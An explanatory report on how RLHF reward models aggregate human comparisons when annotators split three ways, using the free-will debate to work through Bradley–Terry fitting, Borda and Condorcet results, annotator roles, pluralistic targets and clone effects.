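# Disputes with three or more positions in preference-based reward modelling

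## How comparisons become a reward, and what a three-position dispute is

Preference-based reward modelling is a way of training AI systems on human judgments about which of two outputs is better. Chatbot developers use it when they cannot write a rule for what makes an answer good but can find people who recognise a good answer. They use these judgments to train a reward model, a program that scores each output, and then train the chatbot to produce outputs that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

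The procedure is the same for every prompt, whether a user wants a summary of an article or asks "Do we have free will?" Philosophers give several incompatible answers to that question. Someone who compares two essays on free will is choosing between two of at least three rival views, and it is unclear what a score built from such choices measures. This section starts by following a single comparison from the person who makes it to the finished model.

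### From two responses to a label

A developer has a language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next) write two responses to a prompt. A person, the annotator, reads both and marks the better one, and that mark is the label. In *Lecture 2* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter the shorter, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. The other mentions light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first, and the dataset gains a row containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. The row doesn't record how much better the first response was, or whether either was good.

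Before the method was applied to text, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds per judgment. They could also mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare, and the researchers excluded pairs judged impossible to compare from the data.

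Five years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, giving 6 to 36 comparisons per ranking. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. The prompts were mostly everyday requests for writing, answers and ideas. Ouyang and colleagues said more study was needed of how such models perform where people disagree about the desired behaviour.

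Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of the same course that almost everyone trains on comparisons reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", even when the annotators gave finer grades.

### From labels to a reward

To turn labels into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores and choices hang together. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Suppose that every response has a hidden strength, a positive number. The chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B is then A's share of their combined strength. With strengths of 3 and 2, A wins three times in five. Neural networks more naturally output numbers that can also be negative, so the reward r is the logarithm of the strength, and the formula becomes:

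P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

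The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number in place of the next word. Training consists of adjusting it to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which is the same as making this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the two responses have equal rewards, the loss is 0.69. It drops to 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2, and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2. Each round of training nudges the rewards of chosen responses up and those of rejected responses down, most strongly where the rejected response currently has the higher reward.

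Suppose that 100 annotators compare A with B, and 60 prefer A. No pair of rewards can fit all the labels. The average loss is smallest when the predicted probability of preferring A equals the observed share, 0.60, which happens when A's reward exceeds B's by 0.405, the natural logarithm of 60/40. A larger lead would fit the 60 labels for A better but the 40 for B much worse. At a lead of 2, the average loss is 0.93, against 0.67 at the optimum. The best lead would also be 0.405 if all 100 annotators were unsure and each chose A six times in ten. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, this approach treats annotators as interchangeable and treats conflicting preferences as noisy readings of one shared judgment.

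That assumption is optional. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model a useful approximation, "not a law of nature". In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) say the model is the predominant approach but warn that real comparisons may violate it.

### From the reward to the model's behaviour

In the last stage, the language model writes responses to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers penalise the language model for drifting too far from its starting version, because the reward model is accurate only on the kind of text that annotators judged. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures that drift, and developers choose the value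 of β.

The exact solution to this problem multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the starting model produces the two responses above equally often and β is 1, a lead of 0.405 makes A one and a half times as likely as B, matching the annotators' 60 to 40 split. If β is 0.1, A becomes about 58 times as likely. A modest majority among annotators can thus turn into nearly uniform behaviour in the model, and Halpern and colleagues caution that small errors in the learned reward grow in the same way.

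*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a shortcut in which developers train the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. This works because, under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the language model's own probabilities already define a reward.

With or without the shortcut, comparisons determine only the differences between rewards for responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a fixed amount for each prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same trained model. Three excellent responses to one prompt and three dreadful responses to another could therefore have identical rewards. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that responses written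 by their contractors averaged zero, which is convenient but adds no information.

### Positions, responses and truth

A position is one of the rival answers to a contested question, as distinct from the texts that annotators compare. The free-will debate has three well-known positions, which differ over determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Libertarians, in the non-political sense, hold that we have free will and that we could not have it if determinism were true. Compatibilists, in the sense used here, hold that we have free will and would still have it if determinism were true. A third group holds that we have no free will.

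A response may argue for one of these positions, survey all three, or avoid the question. Many responses can also share a position. Halpern and colleagues observe that a language model's responses tend to cluster around a few answers, each appearing in many paraphrases, orderings and lengths. The reward model scores the text of each response, and the standard dataset does not record its position.

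Lambert lists tone, format and length alongside helpfulness and honesty among the things that go into the single number, so a label may not show which position the annotator holds. An annotator who thinks free will is an illusion may still prefer a clear compatibilist essay to a confused one defending their own view. The dataset would record the same choice by a convinced compatibilist identically.

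Even if annotators could ignore style and judge the positions alone, how much we could learn from a preference would depend on whether the positions are contradictories or contraries, a distinction that goes back to Aristotle. Two claims are contradictories if one must be true and the other false, as with "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting". They are contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) illustrates contraries with Aristotle's point about black and white: a dog cannot be both, but it may be neither.

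"We have free will" and "We do not have free will" are contradictories, at least if the term has a clear meaning, so an annotator who judges only by truth and prefers one leans towards accepting it. Any two of the three positions are only contraries. Libertarianism and compatibilism cannot both be true, since they disagree about whether free will is compatible with determinism, but both are false if nobody has free will. An annotator who prefers the compatibilist response to the libertarian one may therefore believe compatibilism, or may reject both and think compatibilism is less wrong. A preference for one response is consistent with that response being right, with both being wrong, or with the other being right but less well written.

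The three positions, as defined above, seem to cover every case, because either we have free will or we do not, and if we do, determinism either would or would not remove it. A philosopher who thinks the question is confused would still reject all three. All three responses could be wrong even if one of the positions is true, because responses usually claim more than the position itself. For example, a response that bases libertarianism on quantum events in the brain could be wrong about the brain even if libertarianism is true.

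Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, as when someone asks which of two poems is better. The free will dispute fits that description badly, because a libertarian usually thinks compatibilism is mistaken, not just less appealing. Yet nobody can supply an answer that all sides would accept as correct.

### A hundred annotators and three responses

A small example makes the bookkeeping concrete. The prompt is "Do we have free will?" and there are three responses of similar length and quality: L argues for the libertarian position, C for the compatibilist one, and N for the view that there is no free will. With one response to each position, the letters can stand for both. The 100 annotators, and the numbers that follow, are invented. Each annotator ranks the responses from best to worst:

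- 40 rank L first, then C, then N.
- 35 rank N first, then C, then L.
- 25 rank C first, then L, then N.

Each ranking implies a preference for each of the three pairs. C beats L 60 to 40, because the groups of 35 and 25 annotators rank C higher and the group of 40 ranks L higher. C beats N 65 to 35, because the groups of 40 and 25 rank C higher. The same 65 annotators rank L above N, so L beats N 65 to 35.

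| | L | C | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| Annotators who prefer it to L | – | 60 | 35 |
| Annotators who prefer it to C | 40 | – | 35 |
| Annotators who prefer it to N | 65 | 65 | – |
| Borda score | 105 | 125 | 70 |

This report uses three summaries of these rankings. The first is the first-choice count, the number of annotators who ranked a response first. L has 40, N has 35, and C has 25. If annotators recorded only their favourite response, the data would contain only these counts.

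The Borda score is the number of pairwise wins that a response collects against all the others, summed over annotators. C has 60 + 65 = 125, L has 40 + 65 = 105, and N has 35 + 35 = 70. The total is 300, since 100 annotators each settle three pairs. Halpern and colleagues define the score as a probability, the chance that a random annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn competitor. On that scale, with the draw limited to the other two responses, C has 62.5 percent, L 52.5 percent and N 35 percent. (Standard reward models turn out to have a close tie to this score.)

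A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each other response. Here that is C, which beats both L and N. Some sets of rankings have no Condorcet winner, because a majority can prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and another Z to X. The two ideas are named after Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces the debate over which kind of candidate should win to an argument between the two men in the 18th century. In the free-will example, C wins by both standards, so the conflict is between C and L, the response with the most first choices.

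Most of C's 125 pairwise wins come from annotators who put a different response first. C's own 25 supporters supply 50 wins. The other 75 come from the 35 supporters of N, who rank C above L, and the 40 supporters of L, who rank C above N. If these annotators judge by truth and believe their first choice, those 75 wins come from people who think C is false. They were asked only which of two responses was better, not whether C was right.

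The data can also omit first choices entirely. Suppose the rankings had instead been L, C, N for 25 annotators; C, L, N for 40; N, L, C for 15; and N, C, L for 20. C would again beat L 60 to 40, both would again beat N 65 to 35, and the Borda scores would be the same. But C would now have 40 first choices and L only 25. Someone who has only the pairwise totals, with no record of which annotator made which choice, cannot tell the two groups apart.

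### How philosophers divide

Real opinion on free will does split three ways, though less evenly. PhilPeople's *Free will*, a results page of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, shows that of 1,758 respondents, 59.2 percent accept or lean towards compatibilism, 18.8 percent libertarianism and 11.2 percent the view that there is no free will. Some respondents endorsed more than one answer. Counting only those who endorsed a single one, the shares are 57.7, 18.2 and 10.6 percent.

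The remaining 13.5 percent fit none of the three categories. The largest group, 4.6 percent of all respondents, is undecided. Others accept an alternative view (2.6 percent) or a combination of views (2.2 percent), find the question too unclear to answer (2.5 percent), or think that there is no fact of the matter (1 percent). An annotator like this, told to choose between L and C, would still produce an ordinary label.

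The division also shrank only slightly between 2009 and 2020. In the part of the sample that PhilPeople compares across years, support for compatibilism rose from 59.1 to 62.8 percent, while support for libertarianism fell from 13.8 to 12.8 percent and support for the denial of free will fell from 12.2 to 10.0 percent.

The survey gives philosophers' preferred answers but not their full rankings, which Borda scores require. Still, if the respondents who endorse only compatibilism would also rank it first, a majority prefers it to each rival, and it is the Condorcet winner whatever the rest of the rankings are. The invented annotators are harder to summarise because no position has a majority of their first choices, which allows L to lead on one count and C on the other two.

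## Deciding what the reward should represent

In the free-will example, 60 of the 100 annotators prefer the compatibilist response C to the libertarian response L. The developer could treat the other 40 as having misread their instructions, as providing evidence against compatibilism, or as having lost a vote. The developer should choose one of these interpretations before collecting any labels, because each requires different annotators, different questions and a different way of combining the answers.

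### What the annotators are for

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that developers give to annotators, usually without saying so. Annotators can extend the designers' judgment, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of a wider population.

An annotator who extends the designers' judgment answers as the designers would if they had time to read every response. A natural question for these annotators is "Which response best fits company policy?", and the designers can overrule any label they disagree with. Coyne's main example is Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, who wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and made 75 percent agreement with their own judgments a soft requirement for hiring. For free will, annotators in this role need a written policy. The designers decide whether the chatbot should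 defend a position (and which one) or describe all three, and the annotators apply that decision. If the policy covers the choice between C and L, the 60 to 40 split means that at least 40 annotators misapplied it.

Annotators who provide evidence tell the designers something they don't already know, either about the world (is this dosage correct?) or about the views of a community (would most people find this offensive?). For facts about the world, Coyne says developers should choose annotators for their expertise. A developer could also give experts more weight. Suppose the 25 annotators who rank C first are the trained philosophers in the group, and the developer counts each of them twice. C then replaces L as the leader, with 50 first choices against 40 for L and 35 for N.

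Majority preference is harder to use as evidence of truth when the two positions are contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false. The usual reason for trusting a majority is Condorcet's jury theorem. Under this theorem, larger groups are more reliable if voters judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. With 101 voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But the theorem assumes that one of the two answers is correct. If nobody has free will, L and C both defend false positions, so a majority preference for either one cannot identify the true position.

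The developer would do better to ask annotators to choose between a claim and its negation. If annotators believe the position they rank first, 65 think we have free will and 35 think we don't. Of the 65, 25 think free will is compatible with determinism and 40 think it isn't. The rankings don't show what the 35 supporters of N think about compatibility, because people can deny free will whether or not they think determinism rules it out.

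When annotators have authority, their judgments give the developer a reason to act whether or not those judgments are right. Coyne compares such annotators to a small legislature, and thinks they can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by them. Agreement among them doesn't indicate quality, since a representative sample should disagree about as much as the population does. The developer owes them fair representation, which is hard to define. Majority rule is the usual default, and Coyne notes that it is easier to defend when people who lose one vote can win others. On this prompt, N loses to both rivals, and its 35 supporters have no other vote they could win.

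Coyne chooses between the roles by asking what standard, if any, settles the question. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, annotators can extend the designers' judgment or exercise authority, but they can't provide evidence. Free will doesn't fit this test neatly, because the disagreement is persistent but hardly any philosophers in the PhilPapers Survey said that there was no fact of the matter.

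In another of Coyne's examples, representatives of the public would decide whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer, even though the winner is a matter of fact. This suggests that, for free will, the reward has to represent only how a chatbot should respond to someone who asks about compatibilism, not whether compatibilism is true.

Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate annotations for separable qualities. For the free-will prompt, philosophers could check whether a response describes compatibilism correctly, designers could decide on the tone, and a representative panel could decide whether the chatbot should take sides. Coyne concedes that this leaves open how to weigh the scores against each other. The same problem exists with a single vague label, but it is harder to see. If developers ask only which output is more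 "helpful, truthful, and harmless", some annotators will guess at company policy, others will follow their own beliefs, and the 60 to 40 split will mix the two.

Responsibility is one consideration in choosing whether designers or a panel should decide about taking sides. If designers decide, they are clearly answerable for the result, but a few people choose for everyone. Coyne's sharpest criticism is of companies that advertise public input but drop annotators who disagree with them, because these companies keep control while appearing to share the blame.

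### Combining people and combining theories

A representative panel combines people. A developer might instead want to combine theories, and the two are easy to confuse because they can start from the same numbers. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish social aggregation, which turns the judgments of several people into one decision, from uncertainty aggregation, which turns the verdicts of several moral theories into one evaluation. In uncertainty aggregation each theory has a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The value of an option is the average of its values under all the theories, weighted by their credences. (This requires the theories to measure value on a common scale, which they may not do.)

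The distinction also applies to positions on free will, although they aren't moral theories. Of the 100 annotators, 40 favour L, 35 favour N and 25 favour C. A single philosopher could have credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 in the same positions. At most one position is true, so at least 60 of the annotators favour a false one, while the philosopher is only unsure.

Suppose the philosopher values a response defending one position at 1 if the position is true and 0 if it is false, and values a survey of all three at 0.6 regardless of which is true. Defending L then has an expected value of 0.40, so the survey is better. If new arguments raised the philosopher's credence in L to 0.9, defending L would be better. A panel meant to represent the public would still have to include the 60 people who favour something else.

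Developers often turn to voting hoping to avoid choosing a moral theory. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this only moves the moral choice, because someone must still decide who counts, how to record their views and which rule to apply. The free-will example supports their argument, since L wins on first choices, C wins on Borda score, and a panel of professional philosophers would probably have given C an outright majority. Voting may still be worthwhile, since people who can't agree about free will may agree on a fair procedure. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject voting, but they want developers to make their assumptions explicit and keep them open to revision.

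### Four targets for the reward

Once the developer knows whose judgment counts, there is still the matter of what the best response to "Do we have free will?" looks like. The simplest target is a defence of one position. The alternatives come from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), who in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* distinguished three ways for a model to accommodate several views:

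- An Overton pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers in a single response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.
- A steerably pluralistic model answers from whichever perspective the user chooses.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a particular population would.

Training a model to defend one position makes sense when the answer is known. A developer confident enough in compatibilism could do so here too, but the model would contradict the first choice of 75 of the 100 annotators.

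A survey has to leave out some positions, and deciding which ones takes judgment. For example, a survey of L, C and N leaves out the few philosophers who accept another view or find the question too unclear to answer.

When the user chooses a perspective, annotators have much less to dispute. If the prompt asks for the compatibilist view, C is the best of the three responses, and even an annotator who thinks free will is an illusion can agree. Baum and Slavkovik give a reason to prefer this approach in some settings, based on the economist Amartya Sen's liberalism condition, under which certain decisions belong to individuals and not to the group. Their example is someone who thinks nudity is wrong and wants their own phone to block nude images. But many people who ask about free will have no perspective to choose, and may be asking because they want one.

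Answering in proportion to a population is a different kind of goal, because no single response can achieve it. The developer has to get the gaps between the rewards for L, C and N right, not just their order. Suppose the three responses are equally likely at the start and β, the penalty on drifting from the starting model, is 1. If L's reward is 0.47 above C's and N's is 0.34 above C's, the trained model produces L 40 percent of the time, N 35 percent and C 25 percent. With β at 0.1, the same rewards produce L about 79 percent of the time, N about 21 percent and C less than 1 percent.

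Even when the proportions are right, each user sees only one position. Whichever position is true, at least 60 in 100 users would read a defence of a false one. That may suit a simulated opinion poll, but it is a poor way to help someone understand the question.

### What two developers have written down

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long accounts of how they want their chatbots to behave. The extension role needs written policies like these, and a company can apply them without human annotators. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a grader model, a language model that checks responses against the company's Model Spec. In theory the Spec alone is enough, but OpenAI found that the checks became more accurate when people added a short rubric stating the crux of each prompt.

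OpenAI's announcement *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules of the February 2025 version, which include "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Both are user-level rules, which are defaults that users can change. When OpenAI released that version, it encouraged thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions that don't promote any particular agenda. A refusal to discuss free will would fall short of that standard, as would, by default, an essay arguing for compatibilism.

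Anthropic's policy for its chatbot, Claude, is similar. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude should give balanced information on political questions, avoid volunteering political opinions, represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and make the best case for most viewpoints on request. In the January 2026 edition, Claude is balanced on controversial topics by default, but operators (businesses that build products on Claude) can turn this off, for instance to provide one-sided material for debate practice. The passage on balance concerns political and social topics, so extending it to free will is an inference, though a natural one, given how far that question is from consensus.

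Both companies thus seem to want their models to give something like a survey of positions by default and a chosen perspective on request. On ethics, Askell and Carlsmith go beyond how Claude presents positions and encourage it to have calibrated uncertainty across them, which is closer to the unsure philosopher than to the panel of annotators.

A written policy also reflects the outlook of its writers. An article in Lawfare describes the ethics of Anthropic's constitution as those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, citing its emphasis on privacy, autonomy and individual wellbeing. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that their approach isn't fully neutral across philosophical positions.

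### What users ask for

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, June 2026) analysed texts by 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, whom an earlier survey had asked to write a few sentences telling an AI model how to behave. A researcher coded each text for the values it mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, appearing in 49 percent of texts. About 18 percent of people objected to AI that is biased or tries to influence its users' opinions, while only 12 people wanted such influence. About 10 percent asked for varied sources or several viewpoints, though some of them wanted this only where there is no consensus.

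People wrote whatever came to mind, in texts averaging 40 words, so the 10 percent figure is not the share who chose a given answer in a survey. Only one person asked for the opposite. Coding the texts also required judgment, and a second researcher who coded a tenth of them agreed only moderately with the first.

The demand for truth gives less guidance on free will than it seems to. Most of those who made it asked only for facts or accuracy, and the facts everyone accepts don't settle the question. Those who explained what they meant disagreed. Some wanted to hear all sides and form their own opinion, some wanted expert consensus, and some wanted the truth even if it is unpopular. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale observe that a single reward model is unlikely to capture all these preferences. Their findings count against a chatbot that argues for one position by default, but don't establish which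 alternative people would prefer.

### A survey that everyone ranks second

The free-will example shows how well a survey can do. Add a fourth response, S, which describes all three positions. Suppose that every annotator ranks S second, after the response defending their own position, and keeps the other two in their old order:

- 40 rank L first, then S, C and N.
- 35 rank N first, then S, C and L.
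- 25 rank C first, then S, L and N.

| | L | C | N | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 40 | 25 | 35 | 0 |
| Annotators who prefer it to L | – | 60 | 35 | 60 |
| Annotators who prefer it to C | 40 | – | 35 | 75 |
| Annotators who prefer it to N | 65 | 65 | – | 65 |
| Annotators who prefer it to S | 40 | 25 | 35 | – |
| Borda score | 145 | 150 | 105 | 200 |

S has the highest Borda score by a wide margin and beats every rival head to head, so it is also the Condorcet winner. But no annotator ranks it first, so a developer who asked only for first choices would conclude that S had no support. Adding S also narrows C's lead over L from 20 points to 5, because more annotators place S above C than above L.

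The rankings don't show why annotators put S second, so this result may be less good than it looks for anyone who wants balanced answers. Annotators may like S because it explains their own position fairly and teaches them something about the others. They may also like it because, unlike the essays for rival positions, it doesn't argue for anything they think false. The same is true of a response that avoids the question, such as a paragraph that calls free will a deep and fascinating problem on which thinkers have long disagreed and invites the user to reflect. If that paragraph replaced S and annotators ranked it second for this reason, every number in the table would stay the same, and the reward model would learn to score an evasion above any substantive answer.

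To separate the two, the developer has to compare them directly and tell annotators what to look for. A usable criterion comes from Anthropic's guidance on political even-handedness, under which Claude should describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. Libertarians, compatibilists and people who deny free will could each check the part of S that concerns them. The evasive paragraph would fail because it describes no one's view. The developer could also state this requirement in one sentence of a grader model's rubric, and can test the finished reward model for even-handedness to see whether the requirement had any effect.

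A well-informed overview can still mislead if it makes unequal positions look equal. More than half of the philosophers in the PhilPapers Survey favour compatibilism, and only about one in ten denies free will. Three paragraphs of equal length, one for each position, could leave a reader thinking that the profession is evenly split unless the text says otherwise. The same format would be much more misleading on a question where one side has almost all the evidence.

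The reply is that a survey can include how much support each position has, and how strong its arguments are, while still explaining all of them. This is a good reply, but it again requires choosing a standard. Support among philosophers differs from support among the public, and neither is the probability that a position is true. Users disagree about this too. One respondent quoted by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale wanted multiple worldviews represented "with equal weight", while others wanted expert consensus.

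S could also lose votes by reporting unequal support. Suppose that 11 of the 35 supporters of N resent seeing their view described as a minority position and move S from second place to last. S still has the highest Borda score, 178 against 161 for C, but L now beats S 51 to 49. Since S beats C and C beats L, there is no longer a Condorcet winner. Without guidance, annotators may prefer a survey that flatters everyone, so a developer who wants surveys to be frank about unequal support should say so in the annotators' instructions.

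## What the standard reward model does with a three-way split

After choosing a target and collecting labels, the developer fits the reward model. If each of the 100 annotators compares every pair of the original three responses once, the Bradley–Terry model fits the resulting 300 labels best with rewards of 0.76 for C, 0.48 for L and 0 for N.

C gets the highest reward although only 25 annotators rank it first, fewer than for L or N. Training then widens its lead. If the language model starts out producing the three responses equally often and β is 1, it ends up producing C 45 percent of the time, L 34 percent and N 21 percent. With β at 0.1, it produces C 94 percent of the time and N almost never, though 35 annotators rank N first. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that with no penalty on drift, the model would end up producing only the top-scoring response.

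### Why the order follows the Borda scores

No set of rewards can match all three results exactly. A 60 to 40 win for C over L calls for a lead of 0.405, and a 65 to 35 win for L over N calls for a lead of 0.619. Together they put C 1.024 above N, which predicts that C beats N 74 to 26, when the real result is 65 to 35. The best fit is a compromise between the three:

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first response | Prediction from the fitted rewards |
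|---|---|---|
| C against L | 60 | 56.9 |
| C against N | 65 | 68.1 |
| L against N | 65 | 61.9 |

Every individual prediction is off by about three annotators, but the predicted totals equal the Borda scores. The rewards predict 56.9 + 68.1 = 125 wins for C, 105 for L and 70 for N.

This follows from how the fitting works. Suppose all three rewards start at 0, so that the model predicts 50 wins in each comparison and 100 in total for each response. C actually has 125 wins, so raising its reward reduces the loss. N has only 70, so lowering its reward reduces the loss too. In general, the slope of the loss with respect to a response's reward is its predicted wins minus its observed wins. At the optimum every slope is zero, so for each response a:

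sum over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of the share of annotators who prefer a to b

The right-hand side is the Borda score of *a*, divided by the number of annotators. The left-hand side is larger for responses with higher rewards, because if *a* has a higher reward than *c*, the model predicts that *a* wins more than half of their comparisons and has a better chance than *c* against every other response. Since each response's total predicted wins match its total observed wins, a response with a higher reward also has a higher Borda score, and the two rankings are the same.

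*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) established this result for reward models trained on people who disagree, though statisticians had related results earlier. It describes the annotator's identity as "hidden context", something that affects the labels but that the reward model isn't given. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to DPO, so training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) notes that developers end up with Borda's rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

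The result has two conditions. The first is that the reward model can give each response any reward it likes, which is true of three responses in a table but not of a neural network scoring unfamiliar text. The second is that annotators compare all pairs equally often. (Developers often add a small penalty on large rewards. This shrinks the gaps but doesn't change the order.)

When the second condition fails, the order can depend on which responses the developer sampled. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of annotator, one favouring the first of three responses and the other favouring the second. Raising the third response's share of the sample from 2 to 4 percent reverses the order of the first two, even with unlimited data. In the free-will example, however, C beats L directly and does just as well against N, so changing how often annotators compare these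 three pairs could not put L on top, as long as some annotators compare C with L.

### When the compromise should win

Whether C deserves the top reward depends on what the developer wanted the reward to represent. If the aim is a single response that a representative panel would find acceptable, C is a good choice, since it is also the Condorcet winner.

A developer would be wrong to read the reward as a measure of which position the annotators believe. Most of C's wins come from people who rank another position first, and the alternative group of annotators described earlier, in which C has more first choices than L, would produce the same rewards. The rewards also put C above L, which is wrong for a developer who wants the chatbot to reflect the population's first choices.

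The labels also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The few low-income users badly need that information. A reward model trained on comparisons from all the users gives higher scores to answers that leave it out, although including it would do more good on average.

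Shirali and colleagues call a related effect "mediocrity promotion". In their example, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third mildly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average value to users (1 against 1.33), but they rank first because they win about 50.3 percent of their comparisons with each of the others. Both margins are small, so the example shows that the effect exists but doesn't show that it is serious.

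They also looked for it in real opinions, using a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The four options ran from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Respondents did not compare the options in pairs. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate from the answers how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each option. They found that Borda's rule ranks the third option first, though it is only the second or third preference of each group, while the average reward favours "not at all likely".

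Ignoring intensity can also be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences. On free will, a developer may not want a few annotators who are furious about determinism to outweigh everyone else. A developer who does want to account for intensity can't always do so from comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from anonymous comparisons, however many it has. The standard method gets that order right if people's deviations from the average follow the same pattern for every response. They are unlikely to do so when one response is a bland overview and another is an essay that some annotators love and others hate.

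Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda's rule. If 25 of the 40 supporters of L realise that C is the main threat and choose N whenever they see C and N together, C's score falls from 125 to 100 and N's rises from 70 to 95, so L wins with 105. But if all 40 do it, N wins with 110, which is the result they like least. Ordinary contractors have little reason to try this, but members of a panel with real authority over the chatbot might.

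When annotators follow different instructions, a reward model averages their judgments in the same way as when they hold different opinions. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They trained reward models on these labels and gave them pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response 4 percent of the time, one trained only on the helpfulness labels 52 percent, and one trained on both 25 percent.

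### A second libertarian essay

Adding the survey S to the set narrowed C's lead over L, and adding a second libertarian essay can put L ahead. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a developer can generate any number of essays, including several versions of the same answer.

Take the original three responses and add L2, which argues for libertarianism slightly less well than L. Every annotator ranks it immediately below L and leaves the rest of the ranking as it was:

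- 40 rank L first, then L2, C and N.
- 35 rank N first, then C, L and L2.
- 25 rank C first, then L, L2 and N.

| | L | C | L2 | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score before | 105 | 125 | – | 70 |
| Borda score after | 205 | 185 | 105 | 105 |
| Reward before | 0.48 | 0.76 | – | 0 |
| Reward after | 1.08 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |

The fitted rewards now predict that L beats C 56 to 44, though nobody has changed their mind about free will and C still beats L 60 to 40 in direct comparisons. This happens because L gains 100 wins from being compared with L2, while C gains only 60. With β at 0.1, the change in rewards turns a language model that produces C 94 percent of the time into one that produces L 90 percent of the time.

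L2's reward is also odd. L2 is only slightly worse than L, yet its reward is 1.08 lower and equal to N's, even though 65 annotators prefer L2 to N. The cause is again that labels don't record how strong a preference is. When all 100 annotators prefer L to L2, the model treats this as strong evidence of a large difference, whether L2's flaw is one awkward sentence or a complete failure to answer.

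If annotators could not tell L and L2 apart, they would split 50 to 50 between them, and C would stay ahead with 185 to their 155 each. L overtakes C only if more than 80 of the 100 annotators prefer it to L2. The danger is therefore greatest when the duplicate is recognisably worse, such as a first draft or the output of an older model.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that, under the standard method, adding a response very close to an existing one can change the rewards substantially. Their remedy is to weight each response by how unusual it is. They represent responses as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, and each response's weight is the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the set. Two near-copies therefore divide a region that one of them would have had to itself. Each comparison counts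 in proportion to the product of the weights of the two responses being compared, and they prove that near-duplicates then no longer have much effect on the rewards.

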